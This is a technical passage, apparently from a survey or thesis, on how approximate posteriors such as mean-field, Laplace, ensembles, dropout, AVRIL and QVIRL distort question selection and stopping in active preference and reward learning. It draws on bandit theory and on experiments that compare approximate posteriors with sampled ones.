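Since the scores tie, an irrelevant difference between the questions determines which one comes next. If the candidates include a slightly longer question along the first direction, with length 1.1 instead of 1, the mean-field learner scores it at 0.088 bits and prefers it, whereas a learner with the exact posterior would switch to the second direction at once. Each answer leaves the mean-field fit equally wide in all directions, so the learner keeps choosing the same question. With a penalty of 0.05 bits per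 question, it asks that question about 13 more times and then stops without asking about the second direction.

The balance between the two errors depends on the number of features. Suppose all the past questions ran along one direction that involves every feature equally, and the exact variances are again 0.1 along that direction and 1 along all the others. The true values of the familiar and neglected questions are still 0.043 and 0.278 bits.

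| Features | Mean-field variance in every direction | Score of every question in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.263 |

With a hundred features, the learner values questions about the neglected directions almost correctly but overvalues the familiar question sixfold, as if it had hardly learned from the earlier answers. Odgers and colleagues prove that in regression, the mean-field variance converges to the prior variance as the number of weights grows. This learner is not at risk of stopping early, but it may waste questions on a direction it has already covered, so the usual account, in which too narrow a posterior leads to too few questions, does not apply here.

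Rescaling the whole approximation cannot restore the ranking, because a common factor never changes the order of questions that are all predicted ties. In the example with two features, the mean-field variances would have to be multiplied by 0.55 to be right along the first direction and by 5.5 to be right along the second. Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict in regression tasks with real data and 500 basis functions. The common factor that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones was below 1 for training inputs and similar test inputs. For test inputs from outside the training range, it was always higher and often above 1. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can represent both variances in the two-feature example exactly.

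### A missed peak

Suppose earlier users of a household robot fell into two equal groups, one that likes fast motions and one that dislikes them. The weights they give speed are near +2 and −2 respectively, with a variance of 0.25 within each group. A new user belongs to one of the groups, but which one is unknown. Pairwise questions can identify the group because all the answers will come from this one person, rather than from a pool of anonymous annotators.

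The obvious question is a choice between two motions that differ by one unit of speed, so x = 1. With both peaks in the posterior, the two answers are equally likely, and the predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The noise entropy is about 0.20 bits, which leaves an EIG of 0.80 bits. If the approximation has kept only the peak at +2, it predicts a 96% chance that the person will choose the faster motion. The entropy of the predicted answer is then 0.23 bits, and the EIG is only about 0.03 bits. A learner that asks only questions with an EIG above 0.05 bits would not ask whether the person likes speed.

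If there is no penalty for asking questions, the learner chooses a different, second question. It compares one unit of speed with another feature that the robot knows is worth 2 to everyone, so the difference in reward is w − 2.

| Question | EIG with both peaks | EIG with only the peak at +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow? | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Speed against a feature worth 2 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The order of the two questions has reversed. The learner selects a question to determine whether the weight is 1.8 or 2.2, even though it could be −2. If the person dislikes speed, they will almost certainly reject the faster motion in the second question. The learner gives that answer a probability of one half and, after receiving it, lowers its estimate from 2 to 1.82.

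A single Gaussian that covers both peaks does better. With the correct overall mean of 0 and variance of 4.25, it gives the first question an estimated value of 0.55 bits, which is still too low but high enough that the learner asks the question.

How well a learner recovers from missing a peak depends on how it updates. After one answer in favour of the slow motion, the exact posterior gives the peak at −2 a probability of 96%. A learner that kept only a Gaussian around +2, and updates it by matching means and variances, lowers its estimate from 2 to 1.5. It needs eleven such answers in a row before the estimate turns negative. A learner that returns to the original two-peaked prior and refits with all the answers could switch peaks after the first answer. But if its optimiser starts from the previous fit, it will probably stay near +2, because the peaks are eight standard deviations apart.

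The posterior of the basic linear model has only one peak, so this failure requires a prior or a model that describes several kinds of people. Myers and colleagues handle such a mixture by keeping a posterior over each group's weights and its share of the population. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* instead uses a one-peaked Gaussian, which it recommends mainly for a single annotator. None of the methods it tested on preferences with several peaks predicted the answers well, not even an ensemble of separately trained networks, so a more flexible approximation may not be enough.

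### The approximation chooses its own evidence

In most of statistics, the data come from somewhere else, and a poor approximation can improve as they accumulate. An active learner picks its own data with the approximation that needs correcting. For a mean-field fit, the loop runs as follows:

1. The fit understates the variance along a direction that the questions have neglected.
2. A question along that direction gets a low score, so the learner asks about something else.
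3. The answer adds precision only along the direction of the question, so the exact variance along the neglected direction does not change.
4. The learner refits. Each mean-field variance is a harmonic mean over all directions, so the fitted variance along the neglected direction falls again.

In the example with two directions, more data made the approximation worse. The exact variance along the neglected direction was 5.5 times the fitted variance at first and 10.5 times after the repeats.

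Selecting the questions in this way does not bias the exact posterior. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) explains why for a closely related problem: the probability that the learner would choose a given action appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels. The exact posterior would still have a variance of 1 along the neglected direction, but the learner would lack the information from the answers it never collected.

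In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) observed misdirected questions in a regression experiment. Their naval propulsion data set had 14 inputs and 11,934 points, which form clusters at different distances from the centre. Each learner started with five random points, then requested 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the point whose prediction had the highest variance. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with random choices, and with exact inference in a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network.

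| Method, one hidden layer | Test error, active choice | Test error, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinite width | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 | 0.15 |

Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1, so the mean-field learner learned almost nothing from its 50 carefully chosen points. It took no points from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the centre, and far too many from some distant ones. Foong and colleagues explain this with a theorem about such networks. On certain lines through the centre, the mean-field variance at a point between two others cannot exceed the sum of the variances at those two, so if the variance is low at the outer points, it must also be low between them. In a separate test with two clusters of data, the mean-field fit was often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident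 at the clusters themselves, the same pattern that Odgers and colleagues prove for linear models.

Active choice did less harm in deeper networks. With four hidden layers, mean-field inference had an error of 0.31 with active choice and 0.32 with random choice, so active choice made almost no difference. Foong and colleagues picked this data set because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the results show that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

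According to *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), actively chosen points bias training because they are not a random sample, and this affects the results however good the posterior is. A gap between active and random choice can therefore reflect this bias as well as approximation error. In the naval experiment, however, active choice improved the results of exact inference by a factor of three, so the approximation is the more likely cause there.

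### Under-exploration in bandit problems

The theory of this loop comes from bandit problems. A bandit learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a noisy reward from it. Its regret is the total reward it has lost by not always picking the best arm. If regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, the learner keeps losing about the same amount per round, while if it grows sublinearly, the average loss per round goes to zero. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws an average reward for each arm from its posterior and picks the arm with the highest draw, so how much it explores depends on how wide the posterior is.

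Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, begin with two arms whose average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. The prior ranks them in the wrong order, with means of 0.1 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. One learner samples from the exact posterior, and another samples from a Gaussian with the same mean but only 30% of the standard deviation, a reverse KL divergence of 1.5 nats.

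In the first round, the exact learner has a 13% chance of trying the better arm, and the narrow learner has a 0.008% chance. Both soon discover that the second arm pays 0.5, not 0.9. From then on, until it has tried the better arm, the exact learner tries it in about 21% of rounds, and the narrow learner in about 0.4%, or once in 260 rounds. Over 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds each, the narrow learner mostly picked the worse arm and had the higher regret. Even the exact posterior given the narrow learner's data left it uncertain which arm was better, because the data hardly covered the better arm.

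Their theorem on under-exploration shows that this can last for ever, even when the approximation is close to the posterior by the usual measure. Let z be the prior probability that the worse arm is the better one, and let the prior treat the reward of the worse arm as independent of the difference between the two. The proof goes as follows:

1. Let q be the posterior with every case removed in which the truly better arm wins. A learner that samples from q always picks the worse arm.
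2. Rewards from the worse arm carry no information about the difference, so the posterior probability that the worse arm is better stays at z.
3. The reverse KL divergence from q to the exact posterior is therefore −ln z in every round, and the regret grows linearly.

The divergence is only 0.105 nats for z = 0.9 and 0.69 nats for z = 0.5, where q drops one of two equal peaks. The data don't expose this error. If the posterior concentrated on the truth, the divergence of such a q would keep growing, but here the posterior never concentrates because q determines what the learner observes.

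The theorem covers every α-divergence with α below 1, which includes reverse KL. It proves that a bad approximation exists within the error limit, but not that variational inference will find it. A companion theorem covers all positive α, including forward KL. It gives linear regret for the opposite reason, because the approximation can make the learner keep picking the worse arm a fixed share of the time, no matter how much it knows.

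Phan and colleagues fix the first failure with forced exploration. In round t, the learner picks an arm at random with probability pₜ and otherwise relies on its approximation. If pₜ goes to zero but its sum over all rounds is infinite, as with pₜ = 1/t, the regret is sublinear for any finite limit on the α-divergence with α at or below 0. The random picks make the exact posterior concentrate on the best arm. The approximation q must then do the same, because reverse KL would become infinite if q kept a fixed probability on an arm whose posterior probability goes to zero. The penalty that lets an approximation ignore probable regions therefore also makes it follow the posterior once the data are good enough. At a rate of 1/t, only about five of the first hundred rounds are random.

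In simulations with 50 arms and 3,000 rounds, forced exploration lowered the regret of mean-field inference. Phan and colleagues also separated the approximation's effect on the choice of arms from its effect on the data. Most of the harm came through the data. Choosing arms with the mean-field approximation gave much lower regret when exact sampling had collected the data, while exact sampling did about as badly as the approximation when it used data the approximation had collected.

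### Linear bandits

In a linear bandit, an arm's average reward is w·x, as in the basic reward model. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024) prove a more encouraging result for this case in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*. With d parameters and T rounds, the known regret bound for linear Thompson sampling is of order d^(3/2)·√T, up to logarithmic factors. The same order holds for an approximate posterior if two α-divergences, one with α above 1 and one with α below 0, stay below some finite limit in every round. The limit may be large, since it affects only the constants. Bounding only one divergence is not enough, because for any single positive α they construct cases with linear regret.

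A mean-field learner caught in the loop would eventually violate the first condition. For two Gaussians with the same mean, the divergence with α = 1.1 is infinite once q has less than an eleventh of the exact variance along a principal direction they share. In the example with two directions, this happens when repeated questions push the exact variance along the first direction below about 0.048. Any other α above 1 has a similar threshold, so the guarantee stops applying in the situation where it is needed.

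In experiments by Huang, Lam and Zhang with 5 to 20 parameters and up to 1,000 rounds, a diagonal (mean-field) approximation did about as well as the exact method. But every round offered ten new arms in random directions, so the learner saw data from all directions, whichever ones its approximation favoured. This kept the correlations between parameters weak, which made the setting easy for a mean-field approximation. A preference learner that searches a fixed pool for the highest score is not guaranteed data from all directions.

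A full covariance matrix avoids the problem more directly. *VITS* (Clavier, Huix and Durmus, 2023) fits one by minimizing reverse KL in every round and proves the same order of regret, d^(3/2)·√T, for linear bandits. It rejects the mean-field assumption because, as data accumulate, the posterior approaches a Gaussian whose covariance matrix need not be diagonal. To save time, it starts each fit from the previous one. This is harmless when the posterior has a single peak, but could keep the fit on the wrong peak when there are two.

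Even the exact posterior may be too narrow for the existing proofs. Jaiswal and colleagues widen it by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. With a fixed power, their upper bound on regret grows exponentially with the number of parameters, d, though actual regret may be far lower. With a power proportional to 1/d, which multiplies the variance by roughly d, the bound falls back to d^(3/2)·√T·log T. But they also prove that, with this extra width, regret grows at least as fast as d^(3/2)·√T in some problems, whereas the best possible rate for linear bandits is d·√T.

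### How learning from questions differs

A bandit learner incurs a loss from every poor choice, whereas a person who answers a preference question usually only looks at the options, so the poor ones do no harm. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with medicine and cosmetics. In a trial for a severe disease, each patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it. A skin cream maker can test many formulas and cares only about the one it finally sells. The paper calls the loss from that final choice simple regret, as opposed to cumulative regret, which adds up the losses from every choice.

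The two goals conflict. Bubeck and colleagues prove that if a strategy guarantees a cumulative regret of order ε(n) after n rounds, its simple regret can't in general fall faster than exp(−D·ε(n)), for some constant D. The best bandit strategies have a cumulative regret of order ln n, so their simple regret falls only as a power of n, whereas trying all arms equally often makes simple regret fall exponentially. A preference learner can therefore ask far more random questions than the 1/t schedule allows, because a random question takes no more of the user's time than any other. But this advantage is asymptotic. Bubeck and colleagues also found that strategies with low cumulative regret can do better when n is small or moderate, and n is very small in a session of ten questions.

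An EIG learner also responds differently to a uniformly narrow posterior. In the two-arm example, shrinking every standard deviation to 30% made the bandit learner stick to the arm it already favoured. An EIG learner chooses questions by uncertainty instead of reward, so the same shrinkage would mostly leave its questions in the same order. But Thompson sampling occasionally tries a neglected arm by chance. An EIG learner lacks this randomness and always asks the highest-scoring question, so it may never ask one that it ranks second.

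Stopping makes the difference permanent. The bandit theorems assume that the learner never stops, so forced exploration has time to work, but a preference learner with a stopping rule may end the session before its first random question. If it continues, the random questions also improve a mean-field fit. In the example with two directions, about 14 answers along the neglected one would bring both exact variances to 0.1. The weights would then be uncorrelated, and the mean-field fit would be correct.

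A learner can also choose poor questions with a good posterior, because EIG counts all information about the reward parameters equally, whether or not it would change a decision. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared three ways to choose questions in a simulated human–robot system. Reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10% took 958 queries with random questions, 563 with the information-gain rule, and 413 with a rule that concentrated on options near the boundary between preferred and rejected outcomes. The paper's explanation is that the information-gain rule can favor remote regions with few data, where the sampled reward functions disagree mainly because they extrapolate differently.

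## Experiments that compare approximate reward posteriors with sampled ones

On small problems, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) can sample from a close match to the exact posterior, so researchers can measure an approximation's error. In the most direct test, the 90% intervals of AVRIL, a variational method, contained the true reward only 52% of the time, and AVRIL stopped improving after ten queries. QVIRL, another variational method, had accurate intervals in the same test, so the result is evidence against AVRIL's particular approximation, not variational inference in general. In older experiments, learners with Laplace or mean-field approximations often chose poor questions, but a robot that used the Laplace approximation learned well from 15 answers per person. Every learner in these experiments asked a fixed number of questions, so the experiments test which questions learners choose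 but not when they would stop asking.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations in a gridworld

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with demonstrations instead of comparisons. An expert moves around a grid, and the learner infers how much reward each square gives. The model of the expert is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(β Q(s, b))

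The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect after taking action a in square s and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted. The number β sets how consistently the expert picks the best action. With only two actions, this model of the expert's choices is the Bradley–Terry model of preference answers with βQ in place of the reward.

Computing Q-values from rewards requires planning, which is slow. The reverse calculation takes one step, using the Bellman equation:

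R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · average over next squares s′ of the largest Q(s′, b)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. All three methods in the comparison exploit this shortcut:

- ValueWalk, an earlier MCMC method by Bajgar and other colleagues, samples whole sets of Q-values and converts each set into rewards. It can sample from the true posterior but is too slow for large problems, so it served as the reference.
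- AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, trains one network to give a mean and variance for each reward and another to give a single estimate of the Q-values. An extra term in its objective, with weight λ, pushes the two networks towards agreement with the Bellman equation.
- QVIRL, the new method, fits a joint Gaussian to the Q-values, including their correlations, and derives the distribution over rewards from it.

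The test used 100 random grids of 8 × 8 squares. Each square's reward came from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, which the learners also used as their prior. The expert gave five demonstrations of five steps each, so the learners saw at most 25 of the 64 squares. Bajgar and colleagues drew 5,000 samples with ValueWalk for each grid. They gave AVRIL two advantages. First, they extended it to use the grid's known dynamics, because the original version updates only the rewards of squares that appear in the demonstrations. Second, they chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk's samples on ten other grids, which a user without an MCMC reference could not do.

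| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted behaviour | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

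Good coverage is easy to achieve in this test. The rewards were drawn from the prior, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also cover the true reward about 90% of the time. Its average log density would be about −2.52, so even ValueWalk learned little about the typical square, and AVRIL did far worse than this baseline. QVIRL did learn from the demonstrations, since a policy based on its mean rewards scored 71, close to ValueWalk's 75, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100.

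The corresponding policy for AVRIL scored −22, worse than random. That policy uses only the posterior means, so understated variance cannot explain the low score. AVRIL's means are also wrong. Bajgar and colleagues found that they lie too close to the prior mean.

The coverage figure combines errors in the posterior's means and spread, so it can't be used to determine how narrow the posterior is. Even if the means were correct, 52% coverage could result from standard deviations at 43% of their true size in every square, or from AVRIL collapsing to a single value in 42% of the squares and being accurate in the rest.

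Here too, a method with a poor reward posterior predicted behaviour well. AVRIL's reward posterior was three and a half times as far from ValueWalk's as QVIRL's was, but its predictions were almost as close to ValueWalk's as QVIRL's were.

### Why AVRIL's intervals are too narrow

Bajgar and colleagues attribute the narrowness of AVRIL's reward posterior to its single estimate of the Q-values. The Bellman equation gives exactly one set of rewards for each set of Q-values, so a reward distribution tied to one set of Q-values keeps little of the true uncertainty. The exact posterior also covers the rewards given by all the other Q-values that fit the demonstrations. The last-layer Laplace approximation makes a similar error by freezing the earlier layers of a network.

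A simplified version of AVRIL's objective shows what sets the width. Take one reward with prior variance τ², and suppose that the mean of its Gaussian already equals the value from the Bellman equation. The extra term is λ times the log density at that value, which rises as the Gaussian gets narrower. The KL divergence from the prior pulls the other way. The parts of the objective that depend on the variance v are

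½(1 − λ) ln v − v/(2τ²)

and their sum is highest at v = (1 − λ)τ². The demonstrations do not appear in this formula. They change the estimated Q-values and so the mean, but λ and the prior alone determine the width. At λ = 1 the variance reaches zero. If the extra term occurs once for every action in a square while the square has only one reward, λ counts several times, and with five actions the collapse comes at λ = 0.2.

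A smaller test on a 3 × 3 grid fits this account. With λ = 0.1, AVRIL's posterior was almost the same as the prior. With λ = 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine squares, while ValueWalk's samples gave standard deviations between 40 and 64 in those squares. With λ = 0.5, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.001 in eight squares. Bajgar and colleagues note that the original AVRIL paper gives no guidance on choosing λ.

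QVIRL optimises a slightly different objective from the usual evidence lower bound (ELBO), so its accurate intervals don't show that the ELBO would also produce accurate ones. The ELBO averages the log probability of each observed action over q, while QVIRL takes the log of the average probability. The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, and the gap tends to grow with the spread of q, so QVIRL's objective penalises a wide q less.

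In the earlier example with one weight, a standard Gaussian prior and one answer at x = 1, the exact posterior variance is 0.68. The ELBO gives almost the same value, but taking the log of the average gives 0.91, which is too wide. QVIRL's good coverage may therefore come partly from this error offsetting other things that make its posterior too narrow.

QVIRL was also less accurate in the tails. Bajgar and colleagues built cautious policies that maximise the average return in the worst 10% of cases under each method's posterior. When they evaluated these policies on ValueWalk's samples, the QVIRL-based policy scored 50 in the worst cases, compared with 62 for the ValueWalk-based policy.

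### Choosing which demonstrations to request

In the active-learning test, each learner started with one demonstration and could make up to 30 queries. For each query, it chose a starting square by expected information gain (EIG) about the reward, and the expert gave a five-step demonstration from that square. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk. AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after 10 queries, which Bajgar and colleagues take as a sign that its uncertainty does not update enough for it to pick informative queries. That would follow if the width of its posterior depends on λ instead of the data.

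AVRIL may also have failed to learn from informative demonstrations, since its mean rewards were poor even when it did not choose the data. In their bandit experiments, Phan and colleagues separated the effect of choosing data from the effect of learning from it by having one method learn from data that another had collected. Swapping data between AVRIL and ValueWalk in the same way would show how much of the stall comes from the choice of queries. The EIG rule was also awkward to apply to AVRIL. The rule needs a distribution over Q-values, so Bajgar and colleagues had to sample rewards from AVRIL's posterior and solve the planning problem for each sample.

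The result applies only partly to preference questions. A five-step demonstration with five possible actions at each step can carry up to 11.6 bits, whereas the answer to a preference query carries at most one bit. The basic linear reward model also has no value function, so a learner that uses it cannot make AVRIL's mistake. Still, any learner that fixes some unknowns at a point estimate will underrate questions about them.

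Bajgar and colleagues also tested QVIRL on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing simulation too large for MCMC to provide a reference posterior. Queries chosen with QVIRL's posterior led to much better landings than random queries, whether the selection rule was EIG or one that targets the risk of large losses. QVIRL's uncertainty was therefore useful for choosing queries there, but its accuracy is unknown without a reference.

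### How much information a badly chosen question loses

Houlsby and colleagues measured in 2011 what an approximation costs when it picks a question. They used a standard data set on cancer and a Gaussian process classifier with probit labels. For every candidate x, they computed a near-exact information gain I(x) with extensive Monte Carlo sampling, and then an approximate gain from a Gaussian posterior. If x* is the candidate with the highest exact gain and x̂ the one with the highest approximate gain, the loss is

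loss = (I(x*) − I(x̂)) / I(x*)

The chosen question lost 7.5% of the available information on average with expectation propagation and 41.6% with the Laplace approximation. When the posterior came from MCMC, the closed-form formula for expected information gain, which replaces the noise entropy with a bell curve, lost only 0.16%. Almost all of the loss therefore came from approximating the posterior rather than from simplifying the formula.

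This measure reflects only which question is chosen. An approximation that halved the EIG of every candidate would have no loss, but it could still make a learner stop far too early. An approximation can also have a large loss and still predict well. Kuss and Rasmussen found Laplace and expectation propagation practically equal at predicting labels on breast cancer data. If Houlsby and colleagues used the same data, the Laplace approximation did no visible harm to predictions there but still lost two fifths of the information in a question. But the measurement covers only one data set, and its labels are medical diagnoses rather than preferences.

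Houlsby and colleagues used expectation propagation in their other experiments, which included three preference tasks made from regression data. Their EIG rule was among the best methods on every data set, but it sometimes did badly on the first few questions, including in one of the preference tasks. They suspect that the fixed prior settings made the model overfit when it had little data, which led to strange questions. They suggest picking the first few questions at random.

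They also tested the informative vector machine, which scores a data point by the entropy the approximate posterior would have after adding that point. On artificial data with a cluster of noisy labels, it mostly selected points from one class within the cluster. The entropy of its approximate posterior fell quickly, but the fall did not reflect real learning. A learner that measures progress by this entropy can therefore appear to learn quickly even when it learns little from its questions.

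### Exact posteriors in preferential Bayesian optimisation

Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches for the best option by asking for comparisons, usually with a Gaussian process prior over rewards. When the answers follow a probit model, the exact posterior is available, so researchers can compare approximations with it directly.

In the one-dimensional test by Benavoli and colleagues, where the Laplace approximation led the search to the edge of the range, the Laplace learner chose every question. At each step, they also computed what a learner with the exact posterior would have asked after the same answers. The first choices almost coincided, but the next three differed clearly. Both posteriors used the same data, so only the approximation can explain the difference. In the repeated runs, each learner collected its own data, so the results also include the additional damage from poor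 questions.

In this case the approximate learner explored too much. It badly underestimated the reward at a point near the best option, which probably made the unexplored edges look better. A posterior that is too narrow in places can send the learner to remote options rather than familiar ones.

Benavoli and colleagues tried several rules for choosing the next comparison, including one that combines the probability of improvement with Houlsby and colleagues' information gain criterion. The exact posterior did better than the approximate one with every rule. In the one-dimensional test, its advantage was smallest with Thompson sampling, which they attribute to the randomness of that rule's choices. Random choices depend less on the exact shape of the posterior, for the same reason that forced exploration helps in bandit problems.

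Expectation propagation misses the skew of the exact posterior too, but *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) found that it usually covers the probable region better than Laplace does.

In *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, Takeno, Nomura and Karasuyama (2023) found that Gaussian approximations can give inaccurate predictions of the probability that one option beats another. An EIG learner computes its first entropy term from this probability, so the error directly affects the question's score. Takeno and colleagues improved the sampling of the exact posterior with Gibbs sampling, which redraws each unknown in turn while holding the others fixed, but computing time can still be a bottleneck.

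*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Hallucination Believer* describes an approach that needs less computation. The learner draws one random sample from the exact posterior and treats it as an observation. Conditioned on that sample, the posterior is Gaussian again, so standard rules for choosing the next comparison are easy to compute. In any one round, this Gaussian is on average narrower than the exact posterior, but a new draw in the next round can bring in possibilities that the last one left out. The method suits a search for the best option, but it would work less well for an EIG learner, because the EIG score measures disagreement among all the plausible reward functions at once.

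*Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* reports that later work has added regret bounds and other forms of comparison. The paper also derives an exact formula for a rule that earlier preferential methods could only approximate. Most of this research aims to find one good option, so its results are better evidence about the quality of the posterior approximation than about learning a whole reward function.

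### Mean-field and dropout networks

The 2019 naval propulsion experiment by Foong and colleagues shows the damage from active choice most clearly. Their mean-field network with one hidden layer learned almost nothing from the 50 points it selected. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during prediction and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. The table gives the test error after active and random choice, averaged over 20 runs.

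| Hidden layers | Exact inference, active / random | Mean-field, active / random | Dropout, active / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.69 / 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 / 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 / 0.16 | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

Dropout failed for a different reason from the mean-field approximation. Its uncertainty stayed high in clusters where many points had already been chosen, so active choice kept selecting more points from them. With three hidden layers, active choice reduced error by about 10% under dropout and by more than a factor of three under exact inference.

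The learners always requested the point with the highest predictive variance. For Gaussian predictions with constant noise variance σ², this is the same as choosing the point with the highest EIG, because the EIG, ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits, rises with the predictive variance s². The experiment therefore tests the same selection rule that a preference learner uses, but on numerical data instead of comparisons.

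The exact results come from a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network, not from the finite networks. To check this substitute, Foong and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an MCMC method that uses gradients to move through parameter space, on a small artificial problem. The samples agreed closely with the Gaussian process for networks with one or two hidden layers. Sampling after every new point would have taken too long on the naval data.

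Further tests show that a more flexible family of approximations would not be enough. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both mean-field and dropout distributions can match any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function. A good approximation therefore exists, but training may not find it. To test this, they started the optimisation from parameters that already gave high uncertainty between two clusters of data, as the exact posterior does. Maximising the ELBO from there removed that uncertainty, so the overconfident solution had the higher ELBO.

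Learning curves like these are an imperfect measure of posterior quality. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* compared dropout with a variational method on images of handwritten digits. The variational method performed better under ordinary training, but dropout performed better after a correction for the bias caused by training on actively chosen points. The correction does not make either posterior approximation more accurate, so the ranking could not have measured their accuracy reliably. On images of clothing, the gap was larger and the correction did not change the ranking. Large gaps, such as those in the naval experiment and in AVRIL's active-learning test, are therefore more trustworthy than small ones.

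### A Laplace-based reward learner that worked

The main contrary evidence comes from robotics. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) modelled the reward as a Gaussian process and used a Laplace approximation to the posterior. They knew expectation propagation was more accurate but chose Laplace because it was faster. Their learner picks the question with the highest expected information gain, using the closed-form score from Houlsby and colleagues.

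Ten people taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately assigned the targets scores from 2 to 9, and the robot did not know where the targets were. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and it learned from comparisons between pairs of shots. Each person answered 15 questions from each of three learners, plus five random questions that served as a test. Afterwards, the robot showed each learner's best shot, and the person rated each one from 1 to 9.

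| Learner | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, questions chosen by EIG | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, questions chosen by EIG | 62% | 3.4 |

The differences between the first learner and the other two were statistically significant. The accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers, so 74% and 62% mean 37 and 31 correct predictions. The ratings are stronger evidence because they measure what the robot learned to do.

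EIG questions also led to faster learning than random ones in two simulations, one of driving and one of tossing an object into a basket. The size of that advantage depends on the test set. Most random motions in these simulations are uninteresting, and Bıyık and colleagues report that random questions would look as good as EIG questions if the test consisted mainly of such motions. They therefore built test sets of clearly different motions.

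These results are compatible with the large loss that Houlsby and colleagues measured. Even with a 42% loss, a question still provides 58% of the available information, which can easily be more than a random question provides. The user study compared EIG questions with random ones under the same Laplace approximation, so it shows that the approximation preserved enough of the uncertainty to be useful, but not how much better a learner with the exact posterior would have done.

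The model's prior may also have kept the Laplace errors small, since these errors are largest when the prior is wide compared with the noise. Bıyık and colleagues used a prior that gives each reward a variance of at most 1. Unless they set the noise much lower than that, most answers would have reweighted the prior only slightly.

In this task, the wrong form of reward function did more harm than the approximate posterior. The linear learner was rated poorly even though it followed the method of *Asking Easy Questions*, which samples the posterior over the weights by MCMC and so was probably more accurate than the Laplace approximation. A linear reward is always highest at the edge of the range of possible shots, so it cannot express a preference for a target in the middle.

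## Approximate uncertainty in neural reward models

A neural reward model has too many parameters for a learner to compute the exact posterior over them, so the learner tracks uncertainty in one part of the model and treats the rest as known. In experiments with a few dozen comparisons, ensembles and subspace methods have learned well, while dropout has often done worse than asking random questions. These experiments all fixed the number of questions in advance, so they could not reveal a learner that would stop too early. Success in them therefore does not show that a posterior was wide enough.

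### What each method treats as known

| Approximate posterior | What varies | What the learner treats as known |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | Weights of the last layer | All the features that the earlier layers compute |
| Ensemble | Choice among a few trained networks | That one of those networks is right |
| Dropout | Which neurons are switched off | The fitted weights and the dropout rate |
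| Gaussian over a subspace | A few hundred combinations of weights | Every other combination |
| Gaussian over a user variable | The kind of user | How each kind of user scores the options |

An ensemble is several networks trained on the same answers from different random starting weights. The EIG formula averages over the networks as if they were posterior samples. When the reward is linear, gradient descent changes the weights only along the query directions of past questions, so the members disagree in untested directions because each keeps its random starting value. Along tested directions, they all converge on the same best fit and stop disagreeing, even if the answers leave real uncertainty.

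Some systems slow this collapse by penalising each member for moving away from its starting weights. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and starting weights drawn from a prior with variance τ², fully trained members have variance V²/τ² along a direction where the exact posterior variance is V. Once the answers have cut the exact variance to a tenth of the prior variance, the ensemble's variance is only a hundredth of the prior variance. An ensemble therefore has too little variance where the learner has asked a lot, unlike a mean-field fit, which has too little where the learner has asked little. Ensembles can therefore choose good questions, but a stopping rule based on their disagreement would end the session too soon.

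Using few ensemble members adds another error. Suppose 10% of the posterior probability lies on reward functions that reverse the answer to some question, and every function predicts its answer with certainty. Asking the question would provide 0.47 bits of information on average. Five independent draws from the posterior would all agree 59% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Across all possible sets of five draws, the estimate would average 0.32 bits. With 100 draws, the chance that all agree is about 0.003%.

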